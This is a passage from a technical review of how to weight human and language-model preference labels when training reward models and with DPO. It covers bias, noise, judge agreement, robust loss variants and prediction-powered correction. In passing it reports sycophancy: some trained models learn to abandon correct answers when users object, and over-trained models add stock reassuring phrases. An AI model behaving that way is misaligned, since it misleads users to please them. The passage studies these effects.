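$$w^* = \frac{s_H^2}{s_M^2 + m b^2}$$

An unbiased judge with half the noise variance of a human rater should get a weight of 2. But the bias term, unlike the noise term, grows with the number of machine pairs. With 20,000 machine pairs and a human noise variance of 1, a bias of 0.005 lowers that judge's best weight to 1, and a bias of 0.05 lowers it to 0.02. Whether machine pairs should get full weight therefore depends much more on the judge's bias than on its noise.

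The formula also assumes that human labels are unbiased. If human labels deviate from the developer's goal in the same direction as machine labels, but further, the machine pairs should get most of the weight in large datasets. Something like this happened in the first prominent experiment with machine labels.

### Constitutional AI

Bai and colleagues used human labels for helpfulness and machine labels for harmlessness. They started with a helpful model, had it criticise and rewrite its own harmful answers, and trained a new model on the rewrites. The new model generated two responses to each of 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. For each pair, a language model used one of 16 principles, such as an instruction to pick the less harmful response, to assign each response a probability of being the better one. Bai and colleagues mixed these pairs with 135,296 human comparisons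 on helpfulness and trained one reward model on the mixture. If every pair counted equally, the machine-labelled pairs carried 57% of the weight.

The human pairs covered helpfulness and the machine pairs covered harmlessness, so weighting the sources differently would have changed the balance between the two goals. A lower weight on the machine pairs would have made the model less careful about harm, since there were no human labels on harm. The experiment is therefore evidence that machine labels can be enough on their own for one subject, but it provides little evidence about pooling human and machine labels on the same question.

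The machine labels did carry something like a discount. Let $q$ be the probability that the labelling model gives to response $A$, and let $d$ be the reward model's score for $A$ minus its score for $B$. The loss for such a "soft" label, and its slope, are

$$\ell = -q\log\sigma(d) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-d), \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial d} = \sigma(d) - q$$

Early in training $d$ is near zero, so the loss for a firm label ($q=1$) has a slope of about 0.5 in magnitude. In one version of the method, the labelling model reasoned step by step before answering, which pushed its probabilities close to 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues got better results when they limited $q$ to between 0.4 and 0.6. At those limits the initial slope is 0.1, a fifth as large, and it reaches zero once the preferred response leads by 0.4 points. Giving a firm label a source weight of 0.2 would have the same effect at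 the start, but training would keep pushing the scores apart beyond that lead.

Crowdworkers who talked to the finished models judged the ones trained with machine harmlessness labels to be more harmless than those trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The test favoured the machine labels in one respect, because Bai and colleagues told these crowdworkers to prefer an answer that explains its objections over an evasive one when both were harmless. The people who supplied the human harmlessness labels had not been given that instruction and often rewarded evasion.

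The machine labels had a bias too. After too much training, models became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to their answers. Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage this, and the answers seemed to improve.

### Human and machine labels compared

The Google study tested substitution more directly, because its human and machine labels covered the same pairs of responses. PaLM 2 Large judged every pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged the two verdicts. They trained one reward model on these labels and another on the original human labels, then used each reward model to train a much smaller language model. People evaluated the results.

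| Measure | Human labels | Machine labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful answers preferred to the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
| Responses rated harmless (starting model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

In direct comparisons, people chose summaries from the model trained on machine labels 50% of the time and its helpful answers 52% of the time. Neither figure differs significantly from an even split.

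The machine labels did this well even though they produced worse predictors of human choices. On held-out comparisons, the reward model trained on machine labels was right 74% of the time for summaries and 68% for helpful dialogue, compared with 79% and 76% for the one trained on human labels. The researchers also compared two prompts for the judge. The simpler prompt led to a reward model with 78% accuracy and the more detailed one to 74%, yet people preferred the summaries that came from the detailed prompt 59% of the time. Accuracy was a poor guide, perhaps because accuracy on single pairs counts noise and bias alike, while training averages out much of the noise.

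Lee and Phatale's team also trained a reward model for summaries on human and machine labels together. The language model trained with it beat the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% when the team used human labels alone. The difference was not significant. The human dataset had about 92,000 comparisons, so there was probably little noise left for the machine labels to reduce. The team suggested using many more machine labels than human ones but did not test this.

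Banerjee and colleagues instead held the budget constant. For helpfulness, $1,000 would buy 769 human pairs or about 98,000 machine pairs. They trained three base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on either human or machine pairs. Machine pairs produced most of their benefit within the first few hundred dollars, and further spending added little. Human pairs never caught up on summaries. On helpfulness, they became competitive only at $13,000, or 10,000 pairs, when they overtook the best machine result for two of the three models.

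These results are weaker evidence about the labels themselves than they seem, because the two sources also differed in their prompts and responses. A language model, not people, scored the finished models, so preferences that language models share could have helped the machine pairs in both training and testing.

When 95% to 99% of a $13,000 budget went to human pairs, the average score of a mixture almost never beat the better single source. For Llama 3.1 on summaries, models trained on mixtures won 52% to 56% of comparisons against reference summaries, compared with 59% for human pairs alone and 72% for machine pairs alone. Label bias in the averaging model can't explain a mixture that does clearly worse than both of its parts. Conflicts between the two sources' prompts or writing styles are a more likely cause. Banerjee and colleagues advise developers to commit to one source, but they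 varied how the money was divided, and a lower weight on one source might have given a different result.

### What current recipes do

Several open recipes from 2025 and 2026, including *Olmo 3*, use no human pairs in the final preference training, so they have no human source to weight. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes DPO on a related dataset, which pairs responses from Qwen3 models with 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters and prefers the larger model's response. At first this training lowered the model's accuracy. After the developers turned off a mechanism that balances work between parts of the network, the same training improved helpfulness and response quality.

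*Rufus-Air* (2026) used scores from a Skywork-Reward-V2 model for training instead of new human labels. It considered three public datasets of human preferences, but only as sources of prompts. Human judgment still influences the trained model indirectly, through the annotations used to build the reward model.

*Rewarding Creativity* (2026), on story writing, pools human pairs with machine pairs on which several language models agree, and gives the same reward for matching either kind of label. The human pairs are those that an earlier filter set aside because the teacher model's verdict on them was inconsistent or depended on the order of the responses.

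These recipes give human pairs no extra weight, but they come from open projects and are a poor guide to what the leading closed models use. Meta's Llama 3 still relied on human comparisons in 2024.

### How often people and judges agree

Banerjee and colleagues had two people and a judge, gpt-oss-20b, make the same comparisons. They also measured the judge's agreement with a second judge, Qwen3.8-27B, on a much larger set.

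| Agreement between | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 and person 2 | 80% | 60% |
| Person 1 and judge | 72% | 78% |
| Person 2 and judge | 76% | 66% |
| Judge and second judge | 84% | 66% |

The judge agreed with each person about as often as the two people agreed with each other. With only 50 comparisons per task, each figure involving a person has a standard error of 6 or 7 percentage points. Both people were authors of the study.

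The Google study made a similar claim for PaLM 2 Large, which matched human choices between summaries 78% of the time, while people in the same dataset agreed with each other 73% to 77% of the time. That comparison favors the model because the researchers tested it only on pairs where the human annotator had been highly confident, which are easier.

Even if a fair comparison shows that a judge agrees with people as often as they agree with each other, its labels may not be as good as a person's. Suppose each person reverses the true preference on a random 10% of pairs. Two people then agree 82% of the time, because they are both right on 81% of pairs and both wrong on 1%. A judge that is always wrong about one kind of response, which makes up 10% of the pairs, and right about the rest also agrees with each person 82% of the time. A majority vote among many people would be right about almost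 every pair, but collecting more labels from this judge would still leave the same 10% wrong.

Larger studies leave the same ambiguity. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared 21 judges with expert human choices on MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons between chatbot answers. The judges matched the human choice 79% to 85% of the time, leaving out comparisons that people had called a tie. Norman and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which adjusts the observed agreement $p_o$ for the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

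$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The judges scored between 0.38 and 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap between the two measures to chance, but chance explains only part of it, since 85% agreement on two equally common labels would still give a kappa of 0.70. The rest probably comes from ties, which the kappa figures appear to include. Ties matter for training because a preference pair needs a winner. If a judge picks winners where people see ties, even a slight bias can decide those labels.

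Agreement between machines can also be modest. In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) prompted an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to reason about pairs from UltraFeedback. Its choices matched GPT-4's labels on 68% of the pairs, compared with about 73% for reward models trained on those labels.

### Position and length

A judge with position bias favours the first or second response regardless of content. Norman and colleagues showed each judge the same pairs in both orders and measured how far the first position's share of wins was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19 points for Qwen 3 8B. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), which tested the order of answer options more generally, also found more bias in models below 32 billion parameters, and much less when models reason at length.

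Qwen 3 8B was also among the most consistent judges, with a reliability of 0.992 on a scale where 1 means identical verdicts in repeated runs. But it made the same mistake every time, so a judge's high consistency is weak evidence for giving its preference pairs full weight.

The size of the position bias depends on the task as well as the judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of only 4 points on MT-Bench. But on summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 comparisons in which that model's verdicts showed a position effect. The model chose whichever response came second in both orders in 794 of them, and whichever came first in only one. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges each compared 1,200 pairs in both orders and had to name a winner. Swapping the order reversed the verdict in 24% of pairs for gpt-oss-120b and 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1.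 Random guessing would reverse it in 50%. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the effect is strongest when the two responses are close in quality.

Shuffling the order of the responses, as Liu and colleagues did, turns position bias into random noise. If a judge's verdict depends on the order in 24% of pairs, about half of those labels will be wrong, which adds about 12 percentage points to the flip rate. Position bias alone is therefore little reason to give machine pairs much less weight.

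Length bias is harder to remove, but it may have become smaller. Norman and colleagues found a correlation below 0.011 between the verdict and the difference in length for all 21 judges. They caution that they used only one judging prompt and one measure of length bias.

Long responses can win too often even when the judge has no preference for length. In Olmo 3's unfiltered data, the preferred response was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one in a fifth of the pairs that a GPT model judged. For pairs labelled by the larger-model rule, which no judge had read, the figure was 564 tokens. At least some of the extra length must therefore come from the models that wrote the responses. The developers controlled for length during DPO and accepted slightly lower performance in return for shorter answers.

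The same is true of Olmo 3's tendency to abandon correct answers when users object. When Blank and colleagues trained a version on the GPT-judged pairs alone, the tendency grew less than half as much as with the full mix. In Tülu 3, where a judge chose between responses from many models, the tendency weakened slightly during DPO. It more than doubled when Blank and colleagues rebuilt Tülu 3's pairs with the larger-model rule. Full weight is thus safer for pairs that a judge has chosen from a varied pool than for pairs in which one model's response is always preferred. A judge may also favour its own writing, which matters most in self-ranking.

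### Errors that several judges share

A developer might try to cancel the biases of individual judges by having several of them vote. Kohli (2026) tested this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main task, the judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The majority answer of 100 people counted as correct.

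If $c$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, then $k$ judges carry as much information as

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)c}$$

independent ones. Kohli measured a correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only $1/0.39$, or about 2.6. The majority vote was right 72% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time.

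Some of these sentences are ambiguous, so disagreeing with a human majority about them isn't clearly an error. But on items where at least 80% of people gave the same answer, the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 votes. On RewardBench, where the task was to choose the better of two responses, they were worth 2.0 votes. The panel was right 92.7% of the time there, and the best single judge was right 95.5% of the time.

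Using models from different companies did little to help, since the three most strongly correlated pairs of judges each combined models from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. Human annotators' errors were more independent. Kohli treated the annotators as interchangeable and estimated that ten human labels were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes.

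Adding more judges doesn't remove the errors they share, so those errors act like bias. A filter that keeps only the pairs on which several models agree, as in *Rewarding Creativity*, will remove many random mistakes but keep the shared ones. Unanimous agreement is some evidence that a label is right, but far less than it would be if the judges' errors were independent.

### Machine pairs for maths tutors

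Petukhova and Kochmar (2026), in *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation*, needed to score a tutor's replies to a pupil's mistake. Language models were poor judges of these replies. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro matched the human choice on 58% to 66% of 337 pairs, and combining them raised agreement to only 67%.

Petukhova and Kochmar therefore used a model to write pairs rather than to judge them. They asked Claude Sonnet 4 to make an existing reply better or worse in one respect, such as how clearly it located the pupil's error. The instruction determined the label, so an improved reply was always labelled as better than the original. Two annotators checked samples of these pairs and agreed with 97% and 92% of the labels.

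The other training pairs came from human ratings of separate qualities, such as guidance and coherence. A fixed formula added up the ratings, and the reply with the higher total was treated as the preferred one. The table shows how often reward models of three sizes matched human choices on 414 test pairs.

| Training pairs | Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B | Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,979 pairs from human ratings | 68% | 69% | 69% |
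| 11,346 machine-written pairs | 69% | 68% | 69% |
| Both sets together | 69% | 70% | 67% |
| Human ratings plus 833 rewrites that better locate the mistake | 74% | 70% | 70% |

Machine-written pairs did as well as pairs from human ratings. Pooling the two did no clear harm, even though machine pairs made up 79% of the pool, but it also helped little. The small benefit is surprising because only about 30% of the smallest model's errors overlapped between the two sources.

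The 74% result is less reliable than it looks. With 414 test pairs, each figure has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Petukhova and Kochmar tried the human ratings with each group of rewrites and compared the results on these same pairs, so the best score is probably partly due to luck. The larger models gained only one point from the same data. In addition, the four people who labelled the test pairs were computing specialists, not teachers.

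The experiment shows that the way a machine pair is made can matter more than how well the model judges. Claude Sonnet 4 matched at most 66% of human choices when it ranked existing replies, but people accepted more than 90% of the labels when it wrote a deliberate improvement or flaw. Part of the difference is that these changes were easier to see. The human annotators agreed perfectly on shared pairs with a clear difference in quality, but less well on close ones.

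### Where full weight is defensible

Judges have improved much more on questions with a right answer than on questions of preference. Norman and colleagues also used JudgeBench, whose 350 items are labeled for objective correctness. GPT-4o, from 2024, matched 67% of those labels, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, matched 96%. On MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences, the same two models scored 83% and 85%. Random disagreement among people limits how high any judge can score, which may explain why the MT-Bench scores are so close. But a bias that both models share would produce the same pattern.

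Full weight is therefore easiest to defend in mathematics, programming and factual accuracy, provided the judge is strong or an automatic check can confirm the answer. It is also reasonable for pairs in which one response was given a deliberate flaw, if people have checked a sample, and for goals that a developer can state as a principle but that earlier human raters did not follow. The case is weak for tone, length, flattery and the tastes of a particular group of users, because people's preferences are the standard there and a high agreement rate can hide a judge's bias.

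The number of human pairs also matters. In the averaging model with equal noise, adding $m$ machine pairs at full weight to $n$ human pairs reduces the expected error only if

$$b^2 < s^2\left(\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{m}\right)$$

If yes-or-no labels have the earlier variance of 0.25, giving 20,000 machine pairs full weight alongside 100 human pairs helps as long as the judge's rate of choosing one kind of response is within 5 percentage points of people's. The margin shrinks to 1.6 points with 1,000 human pairs and 0.4 points with 100,000. A small team with few human labels can therefore accept a moderately biased judge at full weight. A company with a large human dataset would need a judge whose bias is too small to detect in a test on a few hundred pairs.

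## Weighting each comparison by its own estimated reliability

A source weight treats every pair from one source as equally reliable. But a model judge comparing a correct proof with one that contains an obvious error is very likely to be right, while a tired annotator choosing between two similar summaries may well pick the worse one. If the developer gives machine labels a fifth of the weight of human labels, the less reliable label in this example counts five times as much as the other. Several methods therefore estimate the reliability of each annotator, or even each label.

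### Known flip rates

In the simplest case, every label has the same known flip rate $\varepsilon$, which is below one half. Let $d$ be the implied reward of the labelled winner minus that of the labelled loser, and let $\ell(d) = -\log\sigma(d)$ be the ordinary DPO loss. Conservative DPO, which Mitchell proposed in 2023, mixes the loss for the recorded label with the loss for its reverse. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the second loss instead of adding it:

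$$\ell_{\text{cons}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(d) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-d), \qquad \ell_{\text{rob}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(d) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-d)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

If labels flip at random at rate $\varepsilon$, the expected value of the robust loss equals the loss on the true label, which isn't true of the conservative loss.

The two corrections act in opposite directions. Plain DPO pushes a pair towards its labelled order with a force of $\sigma(-d)$. The conservative loss reduces that force to $\sigma(-d) - \varepsilon$, and the robust loss raises it to $\sigma(-d) + \varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$. At a flip rate of 10%, conservative DPO stops pushing once the labelled winner leads by 2.2 points and pulls back beyond that. Robust DPO never stops pushing, because it adds 0.125 to the force on every pair, or 0.75 at a flip rate of 30%. The extra force offsets the opposite push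 from wrong labels, but the two cancel only if the wrong labels occur at random.

### What a noisy label is worth

Flip rates also give a way to set weights. Suppose people prefer response $A$ with probability $p$. If labels flip at rate $\varepsilon$, the recorded rate is

$$q = \frac{1}{2} + (1-2\varepsilon)\Big(p - \frac{1}{2}\Big)$$

Flips multiply the preference's distance from an even split by $1-2\varepsilon$. When $p$ is close to one half, they hardly change the random scatter of the labels. The scatter of the labels' average falls with the square root of their number, so a developer needs $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ noisy labels to learn as much as from one clean label. Each noisy label therefore carries $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ of a clean label's information. The error bound that Chowdhury and colleagues prove for robust DPO implies the same ratio, because it grows in proportion to $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$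 and shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs.

A flip rate of 0.10 gives 0.64, and a flip rate of 0.30 gives 0.16. If the errors are random, the source with the higher flip rate gets a quarter of the other's weight.

That ratio applies to the robust loss, which at the start of training multiplies each label's gradient by $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, or 1.25 for the first source and 2.5 for the second. Plain DPO has no such multiplier, so the best weight for the second source is about one half. The ratio also depends on how one-sided the preference is. If 90% of people prefer the same response, labels from the two sources carry 39% and 6% of a clean label's information, so the second is worth about a sixth of the first.

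None of this holds for a shared bias, where the right discount grows with the number of machine pairs.

### One reliability per annotator

Developers seldom know flip rates, but they can estimate them from disagreements. Crowd-BT, a model from 2013, extends Bradley–Terry by giving annotator $k$ a reliability $\eta_k$ between 0 and 1:

$$P(A \succ B \mid k) = \eta_k\,\sigma(r_A - r_B) + (1-\eta_k)\,\sigma(r_B - r_A)$$

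An annotator with a reliability of 1 follows the true scores. At 1/2, the annotator labels at random, and at 0, the annotator reports the opposite of the true preference. The fitting procedure alternates between estimating the scores and the reliabilities, so annotators who often contradict the emerging consensus lose influence. A developer could treat each judge model as another annotator.

Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, point out that Crowd-BT needs a set of comparisons with trusted answers to give the reliabilities sensible starting values. Their own method does without one. It also describes errors differently, with a competence $\gamma_k$ that multiplies the score gap:

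$$P(A \succ B \mid k) = \sigma\big(\gamma_k (r_A - r_B)\big)$$

When the better response leads by one point, a Crowd-BT annotator with a reliability of 0.8 picks it 64% of the time, and an annotator with a competence of 0.5 picks it 62% of the time. When it leads by eight points, the first annotator still picks it only 80% of the time, while the second picks it 98% of the time. Crowd-BT therefore suits annotators who click carelessly, since they can get any comparison wrong, and the competence model suits those who struggle only with close comparisons. Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, also models rater competence, so that a system can start from old preference data of uneven quality before it collects its own feedback.

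In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) apply the idea to chatbot users who are occasionally asked to choose between two answers. The two answers come from a stronger and a weaker model. Attentive users should choose the stronger model's answer at some rate $\mu$ above one half, while users who click at random choose it half the time. Cai and Li can therefore infer how attentive a user is from that user's choices, without anyone reading the prompts.

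Cai and Li tested this on 400 simulated users with 50 labels each, using a reward model to simulate the attentive user. They dropped the least attentive fifth of users and trained with DPO on the rest. The trained model's win rate against the model it started from was 1 to 6 percentage points higher than with training on everyone's labels. When both answers came from the same model, the filter had no usable signal and gave no gain.

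The method depends on knowing $\mu$. If a user picks the stronger model's answer 60% of the time, the labels alone don't show whether they are fully attentive to a small difference in quality or attentive a fifth of the time to a difference that everyone would notice. The score also doesn't separate attention from bias. The rule that always marks the larger model's answer as better would score the same as a perfectly attentive user, even though it made OLMo 3 more likely to abandon correct answers.

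### Reliability-weighted DPO

One number per annotator still treats that annotator's easy and hard comparisons alike. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, from October 2026, keeps the Crowd-BT formula but gives each comparison its own reliability $\eta_i$. The probability of the recorded label becomes

$$\eta_i\,\sigma(d_i) + (1-\eta_i)\,\sigma(-d_i)$$

At $\eta_i = 1$ this is ordinary DPO. At $\eta_i = 1/2$ the expression equals one half whatever the scores are, so the pair has no effect on training. Below 1/2 the pair trains the model against the recorded label, and at 0 it is treated as if the label were reversed. A source weight, by contrast, removes a pair's effect at 0.

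With a free reliability for every pair, the model could explain away any label it found inconvenient. The method prevents this by charging a penalty for every departure from 1. Writing $u = -\log \eta$, the penalty is

$$P(\eta) = \begin{cases} \lambda u - \dfrac{u^2}{2a} & \text{if } u \le a\lambda \\[2mm] \dfrac{a\lambda^2}{2} & \text{if } u > a\lambda \end{cases}$$

The constants $\lambda$ and $a$ set the penalty's height and shape. Near $\eta = 1$ the penalty rises so steeply that a small disagreement between model and label leaves the reliability at exactly 1. Further out it levels off, so the penalty for a full reversal is finite and a strong enough contradiction can outweigh it.

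Training on a language model then goes as follows.

1. The model trains with plain DPO for the first 7% of its updates, because its opinions about the labels mean little before then.
2. For each pair in the next batch, the method computes the margin $d_i$ and divides it by the typical spread of the 2,000 most recent margins. Margins grow during training, and without this step a fixed threshold would flag more and more pairs.
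3. Each pair that the model agrees with gets a reliability of 1, and so does each pair that it contradicts by less than 0.85 spreads. Stronger contradictions lower the reliability by a formula that takes almost no computing time.
4. The model takes a DPO step with the reliabilities held fixed, and the process returns to step 2.

With these settings, a pair that the model contradicts by two spreads gets a reliability of about 0.64. If one spread equals one point of implied reward, that pair has 8% of the influence on the model that it would have in plain DPO. This is the opposite of DPO's usual weighting, which is strongest for pairs the model orders wrongly. The reliability can't fall below 0.54 at these settings, so the language-model runs discounted suspect labels but never reversed them.

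### Results with flipped labels

The experiments used a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters and 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback, with up to 30% of the labels flipped at random. A reward model compared each trained model's answers to 2,000 prompts with those of a model trained by plain DPO on the unflipped labels, so a win rate of 50% means equal quality. Conservative and robust DPO received the true flip rate.

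| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Conservative DPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Robust DPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Reliability-weighted DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

The rival that did equally well is *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026). It uses the model's margin to divide each pair among three possibilities: the label is right, the label is reversed, or the responses are about equally good. It then combines a loss for each possibility.

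Both methods performed well despite the flipped labels, but probably not mainly because they detected them. Reliability-weighted DPO flagged about 30% of the flipped pairs and 11% to 13% of the others. At a flip rate of 10%, only a quarter of the pairs it flagged had been flipped. PLC-DPO's corrections, recomputed from the final model, identified flipped pairs no better than chance, yet it performed as well as reliability-weighted DPO. Cho and colleagues found better detection in their own tests with 20% of labels corrupted, where a flipped pair scored as more suspect than an unflipped one 73% of the time. Both methods also beat plain DPO when no labels had been deliberately flipped. Some of that gain may reflect real errors in UltraFeedback. A simpler explanation for much of it is that these methods give less weight to pairs whose labels conflict with the model's own ranking, which could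 help even when the label is right.

Another reason for caution is that reliability-weighted DPO resisted flipped labels only with a second pass through the data. After one pass, its win rate fell from 46% with 10% of labels flipped to 32% with 30% flipped. It was also worse at predicting held-out preferences. With 30% of labels flipped, it predicted 61% of those preferences correctly, compared with 65% for plain DPO and 67% for conservative DPO, which had the lowest win rate. A developer who wants the model to learn what people prefer, rather than to score well on one reward model, may care more about this accuracy than about win rate.

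### How much one label can reveal

Better algorithms can improve detection only up to a point. Suppose an observer knows the true score gap $d$ between two responses and has to decide from one label whether it was flipped, with both possibilities equally likely beforehand. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* proves that the observer's error rate is at least

$$\frac{1}{1 + \exp(|d|)}$$

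This is because people sometimes prefer the lower-scoring response. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 12% of genuine labels go against the scores when the gap is two points, and those labels look exactly like flips. The minimum error is therefore 12% at a gap of two, 27% at a gap of one, and 50% when the responses are equally good.

In practice, flips are rarer than genuine labels, which makes flagging them harder to justify. If 10% of labels are flipped and the gap is two points, a label that contradicts the scores is slightly more likely to be a genuine minority opinion (55%) than a flip (45%), so the observer would make the fewest mistakes by flagging nothing. Catching every flip in a dataset of 20,000 pairs, with one label each, would require gaps of around ten points.

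The method works much better when the mistakes are obvious. In simulations where only pairs with a true gap of at least 3.5 points had flipped labels, it flagged 95% of the flips and less than 1% of the other pairs. When the threshold was 1.5 points, it caught 70% of the flips. Per-comparison weighting is therefore best at removing careless errors on easy questions. It helps little on close calls, where one person's label and a judge's may differ without either being a mistake.

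### When most labels share a bias

All these methods estimate a label's reliability from how well it fits the rest of the data, so they need most labels to be right. Reversing every label in the dataset and replacing every reliability $\eta$ with $1-\eta$ would give an equally good fit. Only the penalty distinguishes the two solutions, and it is lower for the one that overrules fewer labels.

That is a problem for a dataset with a few human corrections and a large majority of machine pairs that lean the same way. The experiments above flipped labels at random, so they don't test this case, and what follows is an inference from the formulas. In the earlier example, 70% of people prefer the short answer and the judge picks it 10% of the time. With 1,000 human pairs and 20,000 machine pairs at equal weight, plain DPO would settle on a 13% chance that the short answer wins, a lead of 1.9 points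 for the long one. A human label in favour of the short answer would then look like an error. If one spread is one point, reliability-weighted DPO would lower that label's reliability to about 0.65 and give it a tenth of the force it has in plain DPO. The model would then move further towards long answers, and the next human label would look even more like an error.

Other settings could do worse. To recover flipped labels in simulations, the paper used a version that reverses any label the model contradicts by more than 1.87 spreads. Here that version would turn people's votes for the short answer into votes for the long one.

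Two sets of experiments come close to this case. One group of simulations in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* concentrated flips on pairs with a particular irrelevant feature, as would happen if annotators shared a bias. The table gives the angle between the learned and true preference directions, where 0° is perfect.

| Share of labels flipped | Plain DPO | Reliability-weighted DPO |
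|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16° | 14° |
| 20% | 24° | 22° |
| 30% | 37° | 36° |
| 40% | 58° | 59° |

The gain was small at every flip rate and was gone by 40%, where the biased labels were still a minority. The paper also explains that more rounds of reweighting may not help, because if the initial DPO fit already points in the biased direction, the reweighted model stays near it.

Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues (2025), in *One Goal, Many Challenges*, trained Llama 2 models on data in which they had deliberately labelled some longer responses as better. With 30% of the data biased in this way, answers averaged 407 tokens under plain DPO, 366 under conservative DPO and 450 under robust DPO. At 50%, robust DPO's answers grew to 472 tokens. Treating bias as noise can therefore make it stronger, probably because robust DPO increases the effect of every label and, when the bias is shared, there are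 no opposite errors to cancel that increase. Afzali and colleagues' method kept answers to 363 tokens at 30% and 352 at 50%, but it needs a separate set of examples for each bias, so the developer must already know which biases to look for.

Factor-BT, a 2019 relative of Crowd-BT that Shejole and colleagues describe, has the same requirement. It assumes that an unreliable annotator chooses according to irrelevant features, such as a response's position on the screen, and estimates how much these features influence each annotator. It can separate a length bias from a real preference only if someone lists length as one of the features.

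### Protecting human corrections

One safeguard is to fix the reliability of human corrections at 1 and estimate it only for the other pairs. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) describes a precedent in Crowd-BT, which stabilises its estimates by adding an imaginary "perfect worker" whose reliability stays at 1. Fixing the reliability makes sense for corrections because the editor meant the new version to be better. It suits ordinary human choices less well, because it would also treat careless clicks as fully reliable.

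Fixing the reliability stops the method from discarding corrections, but they are still outnumbered. In the example, the human pairs would regain their normal influence, but the model would still give the short answer about a 13% chance of winning, or less if the method also discounted the few machine labels that favour it. The developer would also need to lower the source weight on the machine pairs.

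As a stronger remedy, the developer could train the first model on human pairs alone and use its margins to set the reliabilities of the machine pairs. The human pairs would then serve as the trusted answers that Crowd-BT needs at the start. A model trained on 1,000 pairs will have low confidence in many comparisons, so it should overrule a machine label only when its prediction strongly contradicts that label. Cho and colleagues' results support that caution. When they removed the warm-up period and the rule that ignores low-confidence corrections, PLC-DPO's average win rate against plain DPO fell from 59% to 49%.

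Whichever version developers use, they would benefit from counting the flagged pairs separately for each source. If the method flags 10% of machine pairs and 40% of human corrections, the most likely explanation is that the model has learned a bias from the machine pairs. A second person should then review a sample of the flagged corrections before training continues.

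## Using human labels to correct the machine's bias

A source weight limits how much a judge's bias affects the model but leaves the bias in the labels. If people and the judge label some of the same pairs, the developer can measure the size and direction of the bias and subtract it.

Suppose a machine judge prefers the longer answer in 70% of 10,000 pairs. People and the judge both label another 500 pairs of the same kind, where the judge prefers the longer answer 71% of the time and people 58%. The judge overstates the preference by 13 percentage points, so the corrected estimate of how often people would prefer the longer answer in the 10,000 pairs is 70 − 13 = 57%. Pooling the 10,000 machine labels and 500 human labels at equal weight would give 69%. Giving each source half the total weight would give 64%.

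In symbols, let $f_i$ be 1 if the judge prefers the longer answer in pair $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $y_i$ record the person's choice in the same way. With $m$ machine pairs and $n$ human pairs, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i \in M} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in H} (y_i - f_i)$$

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gave this approach its current name. The approach produces valid confidence intervals without any assumptions about the machine that supplies the predictions. Mozer (2026) points out in *PPI is the Difference Estimator* that the formula is identical to an estimator Cassel, Särndal and Wretman published in 1976 for surveys in which statisticians had an easily obtained figure for everyone and a harder-to-obtain measurement for only a sample. According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), the survey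 literature dealt mainly with averages and totals, while the newer work also covers quantities that come from fitting a model. Preference training estimates quantities of the latter kind.

### How far to rely on the judge

The 500 human labels alone give an unbiased estimate of 58%, with a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, so the machine labels are useful only if they make the estimate more precise. When the judge usually agrees with people, most of the differences $y_i - f_i$ are zero and their average is precise. When the judge often disagrees, the differences vary more than the human labels do, and the corrected estimate is less precise than the estimate from the human labels alone.

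Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solved this problem with an adjustable weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar y_H + \lambda\,(\bar f_M - \bar f_H)$$

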